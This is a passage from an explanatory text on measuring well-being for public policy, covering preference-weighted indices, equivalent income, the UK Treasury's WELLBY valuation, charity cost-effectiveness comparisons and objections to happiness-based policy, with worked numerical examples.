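Kahneman's reason for his later view is about what people want, so it should persuade anyone who thinks that benefit consists in satisfying preferences. A hedonist can accept it as a fact about people and still think that they are wrong, just as participants were wrong to ask for the longer spell in cold water. That case is hard for Kahneman's later view, because hardly anyone would say that the extra thirty seconds of pain did the participants good.

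The two sides come closest to agreeing on suffering. Kahneman and Deaton took no position on whether governments should use happiness data, but noted that reducing emotional pain would meet fewer objections than making happy people happier. Feelings are the better guide for that purpose, since pain and isolation affect ladder scores so little. They are a worse guide to decisions such as whether to train for a profession, which people make for reasons that may never show up in how they feel on an ordinary day.

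## Indices that weight aspects of well-being by what people say they prefer

A government can measure both feelings and life satisfaction. Since April 2011, the United Kingdom's statistics office has asked adults how satisfied they are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt the previous day, and how worthwhile they find the things they do. But if satisfaction and anxiety both rise in the same year, we can't tell whether people are better off without deciding how much a point of one counts against a point of the other.

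Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, propose that governments ask people to rate many aspects of their lives, then weight each aspect using a second survey in which people choose between more of one aspect and more of another. Unlike the method of Bernheim and colleagues, which covers only feelings, this one can include things people care about without feeling them, such as freedom of speech or a relative's health.

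### Weights in place of prices

Economists already use an index like this to measure real consumption. They multiply the quantity of each good by its price in a base year and add up the results. Prices work as weights because, for a shopper who has spent her budget well, the value of an extra unit of each good (its marginal utility) is proportional to its price.

Let w₁ to w_J be a person's levels of J aspects of life, and let M_j be the marginal utility of aspect j. For small changes, the change in how well off she is by her own preferences is approximately

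Δu ≈ M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + … + M_JΔw_J.

The index is the sum of M_j × w_j over all the aspects, with the weights fixed at their values in a base period. Only the ratios between weights matter. Aspects such as family happiness have no market prices, so economists have to estimate the weights by asking people what they prefer.

The formula becomes less accurate as changes get larger, because how much people value more of something depends on how much they already have. If Ruth keeps gaining money and losing sleep, the index might keep rising at her original weights, even though each extra pound matters less to her and each lost hour matters more. But if people prefer a balanced mixture of good things to an extreme one, a fall in the index at the old weights means that the person is worse off, however large the change.

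### The list and the choices

Nobody knows which aspects of life belong in the formula, so Benjamin and colleagues compiled as long a list as they could. They drew on national surveys, psychological scales, proposals from philosophers and economists, and their own discussions. They broke religion, for example, into 15 aspects that non-religious people might also value, such as being around people who share your beliefs. They also included broad judgements such as "how much you like your life" and official indicators such as unemployment. The final list had 136 aspects, 113 about the respondent's own life and 23 about society.

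In December 2011 they asked an online sample of Americans to choose between options that differed in these aspects. In one question, "you not feeling anxious" would be slightly higher under one option and "how happy you feel" would be somewhat higher under the other, for four years, with everything else the same. Respondents said which option they preferred and whether they preferred it slightly, somewhat or much. A computer chose at random which aspects differed, in which direction and by how much, so the choices respondents faced did not depend on their characteristics.

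Each person answered 11 questions of this kind about their own life, and five in which they and everyone else in the country were voting on a national policy. The main analysis covered 4,608 people, after the researchers dropped those who finished in under eight minutes. That was sensible, since the fastest respondents' weights had little relation to anyone else's. The sample was more educated than the American population and more likely to be white and married.

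The researchers then estimated

P = α + β₁R₁ + … + β₁₁₃R₁₁₃ + ε,

where P is how strongly a person preferred one option, R_j is how much better that option was on aspect j, and ε is error. Both P and the Rs run from −1 to 1, and R_j is zero for any aspect that didn't differ. Each β_j estimates a weight. The table gives some of the results, with ranks out of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of question.

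| Aspect | Weight in personal choices | Rank in personal choices | Rank in policy votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 | 3 |
| Happiness of your family | 0.43 | 2 | 21 |
| Your health | 0.42 | 3 | 6 |
| Being a good, moral person who lives by your values | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| Quality of your family relationships | 0.37 | 5 | 13 |
| Your financial security | 0.34 | 6 | 8 |
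| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 9 | 1 |
| Feeling that your life is meaningful | 0.32 | 10 | 9 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 | 53 |
| Not feeling pain | 0.24 | 49 | 10 |

The exact ranks are imprecise, since the standard errors are around 0.017 and the aspects ranked 9th and 19th differ by only 0.03. Still, people clearly gave life satisfaction a lot of weight without treating it as a summary of everything else. "How happy you feel" came 39th, and not feeling anxious, which the British survey covers, came 92nd with a weight of 0.13. A version of Cantril's ladder came 103rd. The researchers suggest that respondents may have thought the ladder measured their position relative to others, which fits the Lund University experiment.

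When people voted on policy, they gave more weight to freedom and to protection from abuse than they did in personal choices. The highest weight, 0.39, went to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, while the level of economic output came near the bottom. A government that judged laws using weights from personal choices would therefore give too little weight to some of what people want from laws.

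### A small index

Suppose a government lets people draw their pension savings early. A year later, those who did so are more satisfied with their lives but less healthy and less financially secure. The weights below are the ones Americans gave in personal choices. The ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, are invented, and the example assumes that one point is an equally large improvement on every scale.

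| Aspect | Weight | Before | After | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.42 | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.084 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 6.0 | 5.7 | −0.102 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.124 |
| Index | | 7.150 | 7.088 | −0.062 |

The index fell by 0.062, the same drop as losing about 0.15 points of health alone (0.062 / 0.42). A ministry that looked only at life satisfaction would call the scheme a success, since satisfaction rose by 0.4 points. Satisfaction would have had to rise by 0.6 points to make up for the two losses.

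### Trade-offs that start from people's own ratings

The 2011 survey didn't ask how much of each aspect people already had, and it described changes in words. Both weaknesses matter for an example like this. People reacted to "slightly higher" about 75 percent as strongly as to "much higher", so they may have paid attention mostly to which aspect improved and much less to how much it improved. That would make their answers a poor basis for trade-off rates.

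Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, dealt with both problems. Respondents first rated aspects of their lives over the past year from 0 to 100. They then chose between specific changes from those ratings, such as raising one aspect from 58 to 62 or another from 68 to 73. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points. The model assumes that, apart from random error, someone chooses aspect j over aspect k when

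M_jΔw_j > M_kΔw_k.

If Ruth is indifferent between gaining 4 points on one aspect of well-being and gaining 2 points on another, the second has twice the weight for her. The main analysis used 574,282 choices about 126 aspects, made by 896 Americans on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks.

The weights varied much more than in the earlier study. Most aspects related to family well-being, health and finances had 5 to 20 times the weight of the average aspect, while happiness and life satisfaction had about 1.6 to 2 times that weight. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues say their respondents value family, money and health most, though happiness, satisfaction and meaning are still important.

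If health and financial security have weights of 5 and life satisfaction a weight of 2, satisfaction in the pension example would have to rise by 1.25 points to make up for the losses, about twice as much as before. The two studies' results point in the same direction, but they would give a ministry very different answers about how large a gain in satisfaction would justify the scheme.

The most extreme estimate, that parents gave their children's health 67 times the weight of the average aspect, needs particular caution. No single question could show a ratio that large, because the most unequal choice on offer was 8 points against 1. The figure comes from linking many comparisons through a statistical model, so it depends on the model's assumptions about error. A safer conclusion is that parents nearly always put their children's health first.

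### Whether people would choose what they say

All these choices were hypothetical, and some answers seem too virtuous to be accurate. Power over other people, social status, having a higher income than others, and fame after death were at the bottom of the 2011 ranking. But the medical students who ranked real residencies gave prestige more weight than the average feature. This suggests that people care more about status than they admit in a survey, though the comparison isn't exact because a prestigious hospital also helps a career.

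The later team measured how far this might distort the weights. They asked respondents to rate how likely someone would be to play down their desire for each aspect because it might look bad. Aspects that were more respectable to want had higher weights, but respectability accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in weights. That is reassuring about the broad pattern, though the ratings depend on people recognising what others would hide. The revised version of the study gives a range of estimates, from uncorrected ones to ones that probably correct too much.

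The researchers also cite an experiment on beef steaks by Lusk and Schroeder (2004), in which hypothetical choices exaggerated how much people would spend in total but not how much extra they would pay for a better steak. This is weak support for weights like these, because people know from experience what a better steak is worth to them, but few have ever had to choose between their sense of purpose and their family's happiness.

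Benjamin and colleagues accept that stated preferences are biased, but argue that this may matter less for judging welfare than for predicting behaviour, because someone who answers calmly may leave out impulses and prejudices she would rather not have. This seems right about racism or a craving for cigarettes, but it is harder to accept about status. If people really want status and feel better for having it, an index that gives it no weight leaves out something that benefits them.

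### Counting the same thing twice

The formula assumes that the aspects don't overlap, but a person who judges her life as a whole usually considers her health and finances too. In the pension example, the loss of security lowers the index directly, and it also lowers life satisfaction, which lowers the index again. Suppose that satisfaction would have risen by 0.7 points if health and security had stayed the same. Respondents set the weight on satisfaction while imagining exactly that, with everything else unchanged, so the scheme should get credit for the whole 0.7. The correct sum is

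0.31 × 0.7 − 0.084 − 0.102 = +0.031.

The scheme now makes people slightly better off, and the fall in the index came entirely from counting the losses twice.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest testing whether two aspects of well-being overlap by using three sets of choices. People trade off health against life satisfaction, then against feeling that their activities are worthwhile, and finally against an improvement in both. Suppose that people would give up 0.8 points of health for one more point of satisfaction, and 0.7 for one more point of worthwhileness. If the two don't overlap, people should give up 1.5 points of health for one more point of each. If they would give up only 1.1, the overlap is 0.4.

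The test requires people to understand a change in each aspect as the researchers intend, and the team has not yet developed survey wording that ensures this. *How should we measure wellbeing?*, a summary for the general public by Benjamin and his co-authors, says the paper doesn't fully resolve double counting. The later study argues that overlap needn't distort the weight of any single aspect, as long as people imagine that aspect changing on its own. Overlap then doesn't distort the rankings, but adding up overlapping aspects would still count some things twice.

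The simplest remedy is to drop broad judgements such as life satisfaction from the sum and keep only narrower aspects. Life satisfaction could still be useful as a shortcut for estimating the index. A government could track the full index for a few years, find the handful of questions that best predict it, and ask only those in most years. Even a question about an aspect with a small weight could be a good predictor if its answers tend to move with the rest of the index. Whether life satisfaction would predict the full index well is still unknown.

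### Different weights for different people

Eleven answers per person are too few to estimate 113 weights, so the 2014 study pooled everyone's choices and in effect assumed that all Americans have the same preferences. The researchers say governments shouldn't do this. In personal choices, the weights of different groups were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between groups such as men and women or liberals and moderates. But life satisfaction ranked 5th among people with household incomes above $50,000 and 41st among people below that line, so pooled weights would count a rise in poorer people's life satisfaction for more than they themselves would.

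People disagreed more sharply in policy votes. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives, while people's ability to have and raise children ranked 111th among liberals and 8th among conservatives. An index for judging environmental law would therefore depend heavily on how many liberals and conservatives answered the survey.

Separate weights for men and women or for young and old wouldn't solve the problem, because the 2025 study found much larger differences within demographic groups than between them. People's current ratings also helped predict their weights. Older people put more weight on physical health, probably because they have less of it and can't easily get more. A government would therefore need each person's own weights, and would have to estimate them again as people's lives changed. The study's 896 participants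 answered an average of about 640 questions each, so this is possible, but only with unusually patient volunteers.

### Points on different scales

Asking for ratings and trade-offs in the same survey solves one problem with scales, that some people rate more strictly than others. If Ben moves his health rating by only half a point when most people would move theirs by a whole one, each of his points stands for a bigger improvement, so he should demand more of something else before giving one up. His weight on health will then be twice what it would be if he rated as most people do, which cancels out his strictness.

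This correction fails if Ben is equally strict about everything. His trade-offs between aspects will then look normal, and his index will move half as far as Ann's when their lives change equally. The weights fix only ratios within one person's life, so adding Ben's index to Ann's requires a further assumption about how their points compare. The correction also fails if Ben's standards change after the government has estimated his weights. In the 2012 version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues say the method assumes that a person translates the changes in the choice survey into rating points in the same way for every aspect. Their other work on calibration questions could help with comparisons between people if those questions work as intended.

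Benjamin and colleagues also suggest including money among the aspects, which would let them express each person's gains in dollars and add them up. They left money out of the 2014 study to keep the survey simple.

### Equivalent income

The French economist Marc Fleurbaey, Schwandt's co-author, has developed a method with other economists that puts money at the centre. It asks what income would leave a person exactly as well off as now, by her own preferences, if the other parts of her life were at a fixed reference level. In symbols, equivalent income is the y* for which

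u(y, h) = u(y*, h*),

where y is her actual income, h is her actual health or another part of life, and h* is the reference level.

Suppose Ann earns £40,000 and has chronic back pain, while Ben earns £32,000 and is healthy. Ann would find £30,000 with a healthy back just as good. With good health as the reference, her equivalent income is £30,000 and Ben's is £32,000, so Ben counts as better off. This is true even if Ann rates her life an 8 and Ben rates his a 6, because the method uses only their incomes and how much income each would give up for good health.

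Economists can ask people directly about such trades or estimate them from happiness data. As Benjamin and colleagues note, Fleurbaey, Erik Schokkaert and Koen Decancq proposed in 2009 to use a life satisfaction question as the main source of information about preferences. Suppose a survey finds that

S = a + b ln y + ch,

where S is life satisfaction and h is 1 for a healthy person and 0 for someone in pain. Setting Ann's present satisfaction equal to her satisfaction with a healthy back gives

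y* = y × e^(−c/b).

The term a, which represents how generously she scores in general, has dropped out. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.2, Ann's equivalent income is about £26,800, well below Ben's.

But this version takes its trade-off rates from satisfaction data, and the surveys of choice and anticipated well-being found that money counts for more when people choose than when they predict their well-being. If b should be 1.0, Ann's equivalent income is about £32,700 and she is slightly better off than Ben. Asking people directly for their trade-off rates avoids this error but brings back the problems of hypothetical choices.

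The ranking can also depend on the reference level. Suppose Ben minds pain less than Ann does and would need only £4,000 more to put up with it. If the reference is back pain, Ben's equivalent income is £36,000 and Ann's is £40,000, so Ann is now ahead, though neither person's preferences have changed. Defenders of the method usually choose good health as the reference, arguing that two healthy people can be compared by income whatever each thinks about illness. That is a reasonable judgement about fairness, but it doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

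Equivalent income works better than the 2014 index when people's lives differ greatly, and it gives every person's result in the same unit. But it is harder to apply to things that people resist pricing. Someone can say whether she would prefer a better relationship with her sister or a more meaningful job without knowing what either is worth in pounds.

### Whether preferences should set the weights

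Every index weights its components, even if it appears not to. The "misery index", an old summary of how an economy is doing, adds the unemployment rate to the inflation rate, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. Someone has to choose the weights, and Benjamin and colleagues think it is more respectful to base them on what people say about their own lives than on expert opinion.

This is a good argument against experts who prefer other values, but it doesn't show that the weights measure each person's own benefit. Family ranks first in both studies, so Hausman and McPherson's point about wanting things for someone else's sake especially applies here. Adding up the indices across a country makes the problem worse, because a child's illness counts in the child's index and again in each parent's. The 2012 version of the paper notes that if an index should leave out what people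 want for others, it should omit aspects of other people's lives, but that would remove what respondents cared about most.

Preferences can also rest on poor predictions of how people would feel. Respondents ranked not feeling pain only 49th among the things they wanted for themselves, although Kahneman and Deaton found that headaches were associated with a very large drop in positive feelings. People in good health may not remember or imagine what constant pain is like. Hardship can distort the weights too. The woman whose family never let her take a job might put little weight on independence, and an index built on her answers would hardly rise if a law gave it to her.

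A hedonist would estimate how much each aspect changes people's feelings and use those estimates as the weights. Benjamin and colleagues mention that the survey could be adapted for anyone who believes welfare is life satisfaction, by asking which option people expect to make them more satisfied with their lives. Those who want preferences to decide could instead ask people who have experienced both sides of a trade. Someone who has recovered from back pain is a better judge of how much money being free of it is worth than someone who has only imagined it, provided that she remembers the pain accurately.

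## Life satisfaction as the unit of benefit in public spending and charity

When British government officials include well-being in a cost-benefit analysis, they mostly convert answers to the life satisfaction question into pounds, which is simpler than using an index. Their unit, the WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. Someone whose satisfaction rises by half a point for two years gains one WELLBY, and ten people who each gain 0.1 points for a year gain one between them.

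HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per participant per year. To update the value, officials multiply it by the ratio of current to 2019 prices and by the same ratio for output per person, raised to the power 1.3. If prices had risen by 25 percent since 2019 and output per person by 2 percent (invented figures), a WELLBY would now be worth £13,000 × 1.25 × 1.02^1.3, or about £16,700.

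This value is still in force. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging spending proposals, refers readers to the well-being guidance for the latest figure. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Chancellor planned to update that guidance, she cited the 2021 text and promised no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Officials used the method in a 2022 strategy paper to estimate that raising life satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*. Dayson, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used WELLBYs in an economic evaluation of social prescribing, in which health workers refer patients to activities in their community.

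### Compensating income

Economists were pricing things with satisfaction data well before anyone spoke of WELLBYs. They estimate an equation like the one for equivalent income,

S = a + b ln y − cN,

where S is life satisfaction, y is income, and N is 1 for people on a noisy street and 0 for everyone else. They then ask how much extra income, Δ, would bring someone on the noisy street up to the satisfaction she would have on a quiet one. This requires b ln(y + Δ) − c = b ln y, which gives

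Δ / y = e^(c/b) − 1.

Suppose noise lowers satisfaction by 0.1 and satisfaction rises by 0.2 for each unit of log income. Income would then have to rise by e^0.5 − 1, or about 65 percent, to offset the noise. For a person on £30,000, that is about £19,500 a year.

That is the compensation she would need to accept the noise. The most she could pay to escape it without becoming less satisfied is a smaller share of her income, 1 − e^(−c/b), or 39 percent (£11,800). The two amounts differ because a pound matters more to people when they are poorer. Even the lower amount is far more than most people would pay for a quieter street.

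The answer depends heavily on b, and estimates of b vary widely. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which reviewed the options for the Treasury guidance, collected estimates on a common 0-to-10 scale. The last column shows the results of applying some of them to the same noisy street.

| Source of the estimate | b | Compensation for someone on £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | £34,700 |
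| Swedish lottery winners, long run | 0.35 to 0.50 | £9,900 to £6,600 |
| British lottery winners | 1.7 | £1,800 |
| Study based on people's willingness to pay | 1.96 | £1,600 |

### Where the £13,000 comes from

The Treasury built its range from two calculations. The lower one starts from the official value of a QALY, a year of life in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumed that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead. A healthy year is therefore worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, and one WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7, or £10,023.

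The upper estimate uses the largest coefficient in the table, 1.96. For a small change in income, each extra pound adds b/y points of satisfaction, where b is the coefficient and y is income, so a point of satisfaction costs y/b pounds. With average earnings of £30,673, that is £30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649. The Treasury rounded the upper and lower estimates and took their midpoint.

Both ends of the range depend on what people say they would pay. The QALY value comes from surveys of willingness to pay for reductions in risk, and the coefficient of 1.96 does too, according to the government's discussion paper. Stated preferences therefore largely determine the monetary value of each unit of benefit, although life satisfaction determines how many units a policy produces.

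The discussion paper describes the Swedish range of 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust estimate of income's long-run effect. It still sets that range aside, mainly because a coefficient of 0.35 would make one WELLBY worth about £80,000, more than a year of healthy life. A healthy year contains several WELLBYs, so the two prices can't both be right, but the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. The official value of a life year could be too low, or satisfaction data could understate what money does for people. Choosing the coefficient that fits existing prices keeps government spending decisions consistent with one another, which is a reasonable administrative aim, but that consistency isn't evidence about the true price.

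The value placed on a job depends heavily on this choice. The Treasury's example estimates that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of lost wages, and values that loss at £5,980 a year. The regressions that Kaiser and Lepinteur reran implied that income would have to grow about elevenfold to make up for unemployment. The discussion paper acknowledges that its approach may undervalue a job.

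The Treasury also set the same price for rich and poor and for every point on the scale, so a fall of 0.7 points for one person counts the same as a fall of 0.1 for each of seven people. This is easy to apply, but *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) argues that even if people space the numbers on the scale evenly, the steps needn't be equally valuable to them. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) showed members of the public how life satisfaction is spread across the UK population and asked them how valuable a one-point gain is from each starting level. A government could use answers like these to give more weight to gains for the least satisfied.

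### Floods valued in two ways

The Treasury guidance includes a comparison from a 2018 study for Anglian Water, a water company in eastern England. Daniel Fujiwara and colleagues matched flood records to answers in a national survey and estimated how much floods lowered life satisfaction. The company also had stated preference values for avoiding floods. The table gives both values per property, using the £13,000 price to convert the satisfaction losses into money.

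| Kind of flood | Satisfaction data | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The satisfaction values are 1.3 to 2.3 times as high as the stated preference values. HM Treasury suggests that this is partly because the satisfaction data came from people who had been flooded, while the stated preference surveys asked about reducing a hypothetical risk.

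The two methods' results look fairly close, but this is weak support for either method. The price of £13,000 per WELLBY is itself partly based on willingness to pay, and at £80,000 the first column would be about six times as large. The per-property figures also depend on further steps, which the guidance leaves to the original study. Sewage in the home lowered satisfaction by 0.508 points for six months, which on its own comes to only about £3,300 for one person. Fujiwara and his colleagues also warned that unobserved differences between flooded and unflooded households might affect the estimates.

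### Why satisfaction values tend to be higher

One explanation is that the income coefficient, b, is too low, since dividing by a small b inflates the estimated money value of everything else. Surveys measure income badly, and regressions that hold health and housing constant leave out some of what money buys. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) adds that some respondents, especially those with less education, use only a few numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10, and estimates that this biases the income coefficient downward by nearly 40 percent. If the 0.2 in the noise example were 40 percent too low, the true figure would be 0.33 and the compensation would fall from 65 to 35 percent of income. But happier people also go on to earn more, which biases the coefficient upward.

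Housing markets also complicate the comparison. As in Stutzer and Frey's test of commuting, cheaper homes can make up for some of the harm, so a regression that ignores housing costs measures only the harm that remains. The discount on the house measures the rest, and the full cost is the sum of the two. The satisfaction value can therefore differ from the discount without contradicting it.

Alternatively, both numbers may be accurate, and people may give money more weight when they choose than when they predict their well-being, as Benjamin's surveys found. In that case, better data would not close the gap.

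Estimates of b vary so widely that a biased coefficient could explain most gaps of the size in the flood study. Bias explains less of the gap in the noise example, because b is low even for Swedish lottery winners, who got their money by chance. Some of the difference is probably real. Analysts have to decide case by case. The Treasury tells them to start with market prices and purchases, but to use other evidence where buyers probably mispredict what they will get. It also warns against using life satisfaction for small or one-off benefits, such as a trip to the cinema or a slightly safer road, because these hardly affect people's answers.

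### Therapy against cash transfers

Analysts can compare two programmes that both aim to improve well-being without putting a monetary value on a WELLBY. In a Treasury illustration, one programme costs £2,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, which works out at about £3,200 per WELLBY. Another costs £550 per person and raises it by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY, so it is better value.

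The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that Michael Plant founded, applies this method to charities. Its best-known comparison is between StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression in Uganda and Zambia, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households. In 2022 the institute estimated that StrongMinds did about nine times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly.

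Such an estimate combines the initial effect, how quickly it fades, and how much the rest of the household benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that therapy raises a woman's satisfaction by 1 point and the gain shrinks steadily to nothing over four years. She gains 1 × 4 / 2 = 2 WELLBYs. If each of four relatives gains 38 percent as much, they gain another 3.04 in total, so most of the benefit goes to the relatives.

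GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, published an assessment in 2023 that put StrongMinds at about 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash. It made several objections:

- Few studies had measured the benefits to relatives.
- Trials probably overstate what the charity achieves, since participants may report the improvement they think interviewers want, and large programmes may deliver less than small trials.
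- Most of the therapy evidence came from questionnaires about depression, and an improvement on those may not bring an equal improvement in life satisfaction.
- The institute's figures implied that treating about 20 people was worth more than preventing a child's death, which GiveWell found hard to believe.

The institute accepted some of this criticism, and had already lowered its estimate of relatives' gains from 53 to 38 percent of the patient's after outside criticism. But it replied that many of GiveWell's other discounts were judgement calls based on little evidence, and that therapy was more cost-effective than cash even on GiveWell's figures. After a new analysis in late 2023, it cut its own estimate to about four times the cost-effectiveness of cash.

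GiveWell was therefore right that the original figure was too high, though the therapy still looks better than cash by both accounts. Most of the dispute was about effect sizes and would have arisen with any measure of benefit. Therapy also poses a problem more particular to self-reports, because it teaches people to judge their lives differently, so part of a patient's reported gain may come from a new idea of what counts as an 8.

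The fourth objection is about values. GiveWell weighs extra income against saved lives using moral weights based partly on a survey of people in Kenya and Ghana about the trade-offs they would make. The two evaluators thus differ much as economists who trust stated preferences differ from those who trust satisfaction scores.

### The neutral point

To compare the therapy with preventing a child's death, an evaluator must decide how many WELLBYs a year of life contains. That requires a neutral point, the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A saved life is worth

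(average satisfaction − neutral point) × years gained.

The neutral point makes no difference to the measured benefit of programmes that only improve lives, since a rise in life satisfaction from 4 to 5 is a gain of one point wherever the neutral point is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $5,000 can either prevent the death of a child who would then live another 50 years at an average life satisfaction of 4.5, or pay for therapy that produces 100 WELLBYs.

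| Neutral point | WELLBYs from preventing the death | Better use of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | Preventing the death |
| 1 | 175 | Preventing the death |
| 2 | 125 | Preventing the death |
| 3 | 75 | Therapy |
| 5 | −25 | Therapy |

The Happier Lives Institute found the same sensitivity in 2022 when it compared StrongMinds, which provides therapy, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Depending on assumptions about the neutral point and how bad death is at different ages, the results ranged from nets being 1.3 times as cost-effective as therapy to therapy being 12 times as cost-effective as nets. The institute later lowered its estimate for therapy, which should shift the whole range towards nets.

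Researchers have tried to locate the neutral point by asking people at what score they would be indifferent between living and dying. One small British study, by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues, put it at around 2. The Treasury chose 1, arguing that far fewer people kill themselves than report a satisfaction of 2 or lower. Suicide rates are poor evidence of the neutral point, because people may stay alive for their children's sake, out of fear, or in the hope of better years, even if their present life is bad for them. The midpoint of 5 naturally means "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", but using it as the neutral point implies that saving someone whose satisfaction will stay at 4 harms them, when a person can be dissatisfied with a life that is still well worth living.

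The Treasury's choice of neutral point also affects the price it puts on a WELLBY. With a neutral point of 2, a healthy year would contain six WELLBYs, each worth £11,693 instead of £10,023. A year at a satisfaction of 4 would then be worth two WELLBYs, or about £23,400, a third of the value of a year at 8. Officials avoid putting a lower price on unhappy people's lives by keeping the established QALY values for effects on life and health and using WELLBYs mainly for benefits that those values don't cover.

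## Objections that happiness-based policy overrides people's choices

The Treasury puts the same price on a point of satisfaction whether it comes from a quieter street or from a law that stops people doing something they want to do. Many people who would accept the first use of happiness data object to the second. Governments can use the data in three ways:

- They can use it where there is no choice to consult, as with clean air. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, lists studies that used satisfaction data to value airport noise, air pollution, crime, floods, terrorism and wind turbines.
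- They can use it to inform people who then choose. A ministry could tell house buyers that people with long commutes report lower satisfaction, and Ruth could read this and buy the house anyway.
- They can use it to restrict or tax a choice. The same ministry could ban new houses at the edge of the city, or tax them until few people wanted one.

The objection that happiness-based policy overrides people's choices applies mainly to bans and taxes, and more to bans, since a tax leaves the option open at a higher price. A government deciding how much to spend on noise barriers has to pick some amount with or without happiness data, so using the data doesn't override anyone's decision. Bad information could mislead a house buyer, but she can ignore it.

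Some policies steer people without removing an option, such as putting cigarettes out of sight in shops. Defenders call this libertarian paternalism. *Learning Normative Lessons From Behavioural Public Policy for Well-Being Public Policy* (Fabian, 2021) describes three conditions on it: officials must be open about how they are trying to change behaviour, keep every choice available, and let citizens decide for themselves what counts as a better choice. Fabian thinks these conditions fit many well-being policies badly, because such policies often try to improve people's mental states directly. A school course in emotional skills does this, and a pupil in a compulsory class has no options for the government to preserve.

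### Opportunity instead of welfare

The economist Robert Sugden, who wrote with Kahneman about measured feelings, argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that economists should address their advice to individuals who want to know which rules would benefit all of them, not to an imagined planner who wants to maximise welfare. He judges rules by the opportunities they give people, and holds that it is better for a person to have more options, whatever she chooses and even if her choices are inconsistent. If a ban on houses means Ruth can choose only a flat, she is worse off by this standard, even if she reports higher life satisfaction.

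This avoids having to decide which of a person's preferences is the true one. A smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit and buys cigarettes on Monday is the same person on both days, and Sugden sees no reason for an economist to favor Sunday's resolution over Monday's choice. He also doubts that people who admit to weak willpower generally want someone else to correct it.

But options can be a burden. Norma feels too guilty to take all the money herself, so she would be better off if someone gave it to her, yet Sugden's standard favours letting her choose. The argument for letting people choose is more convincing for houses than for addictive goods, because some people would gladly give up the option of buying a cigarette.

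### Goods that a happiness score leaves out

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to happiness as a standard but does not propose choice as the alternative. In *Who Is the Happy Warrior?* (2008), she argues that people value worthwhile activity as well as feeling satisfied, and that a good life can include a lot of risk and pain. Grief and anger are sometimes the right response, so a government that always tried to reduce them would sometimes make lives worse. She also doubts that a single number can sum up things as different as friendship and health.

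Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee a set of capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things, such as living in good health, getting an education and taking part in politics. People then decide whether to use them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. By this standard, the woman whose family never let her take a job has lost something important, even though she rates her life an 8.

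The capability approach accounts for her case better than either her happiness score or her choice does. However, someone has to draw up the list of capabilities, and people who disagree with the list could object that it overrides their choices too.

### Governments that control the number they are judged by

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey and his colleagues object to happiness maximisation mainly because of how governments behave. Frey and Stutzer (2011) say that researchers tend to assume a "benevolent dictator" who will carry out whatever the data recommend. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue that once a government makes a national happiness index its goal, the index stops being trustworthy, because citizens have a reason to answer strategically and the government has a reason to manipulate the result.

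A government could raise its reported average happiness without falsifying any answers. In an invented example, 95 percent of people live in private homes and average 7.5, while 5 percent live in prisons, hospitals and care homes and average 4.5, so the national average is 7.35. Switching to a survey that covers only private homes would raise the reported average to 7.5. That apparent gain of 0.15 points is more than half the gap between Germans with short and long commutes. Moving the political questions to the end of the questionnaire could also raise the average.

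Citizens are probably less of a threat to the accuracy of happiness figures than governments are. One answer among thousands hardly changes the average, so few people would gain by lying, though some might give a low score as a protest. Governments can also be tempted to redefine unemployment or poverty, so the problem isn't unique to happiness. An independent statistics office with a fixed questionnaire would prevent crude manipulation, but it couldn't stop a government from paying for campaigns that teach people to rate the same lives more highly.

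In *Should National Happiness be Maximized*, Frey and Stutzer (2006) conclude that researchers should use their findings to improve the processes through which people express their preferences, rather than to maximise total happiness. Stutzer would treat happiness research as one input to democratic debate, which he thinks makes mistakes less dangerous because a finding must withstand political discussion before it affects anyone.

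A 1972 reform in the United Kingdom made pupils stay in school for an extra year. Stutzer cites one study that found the extra year raised life satisfaction and another that found the extra year reduced it. If a ministry had followed satisfaction data automatically, its decision to keep or repeal the law would have depended on which study it used.

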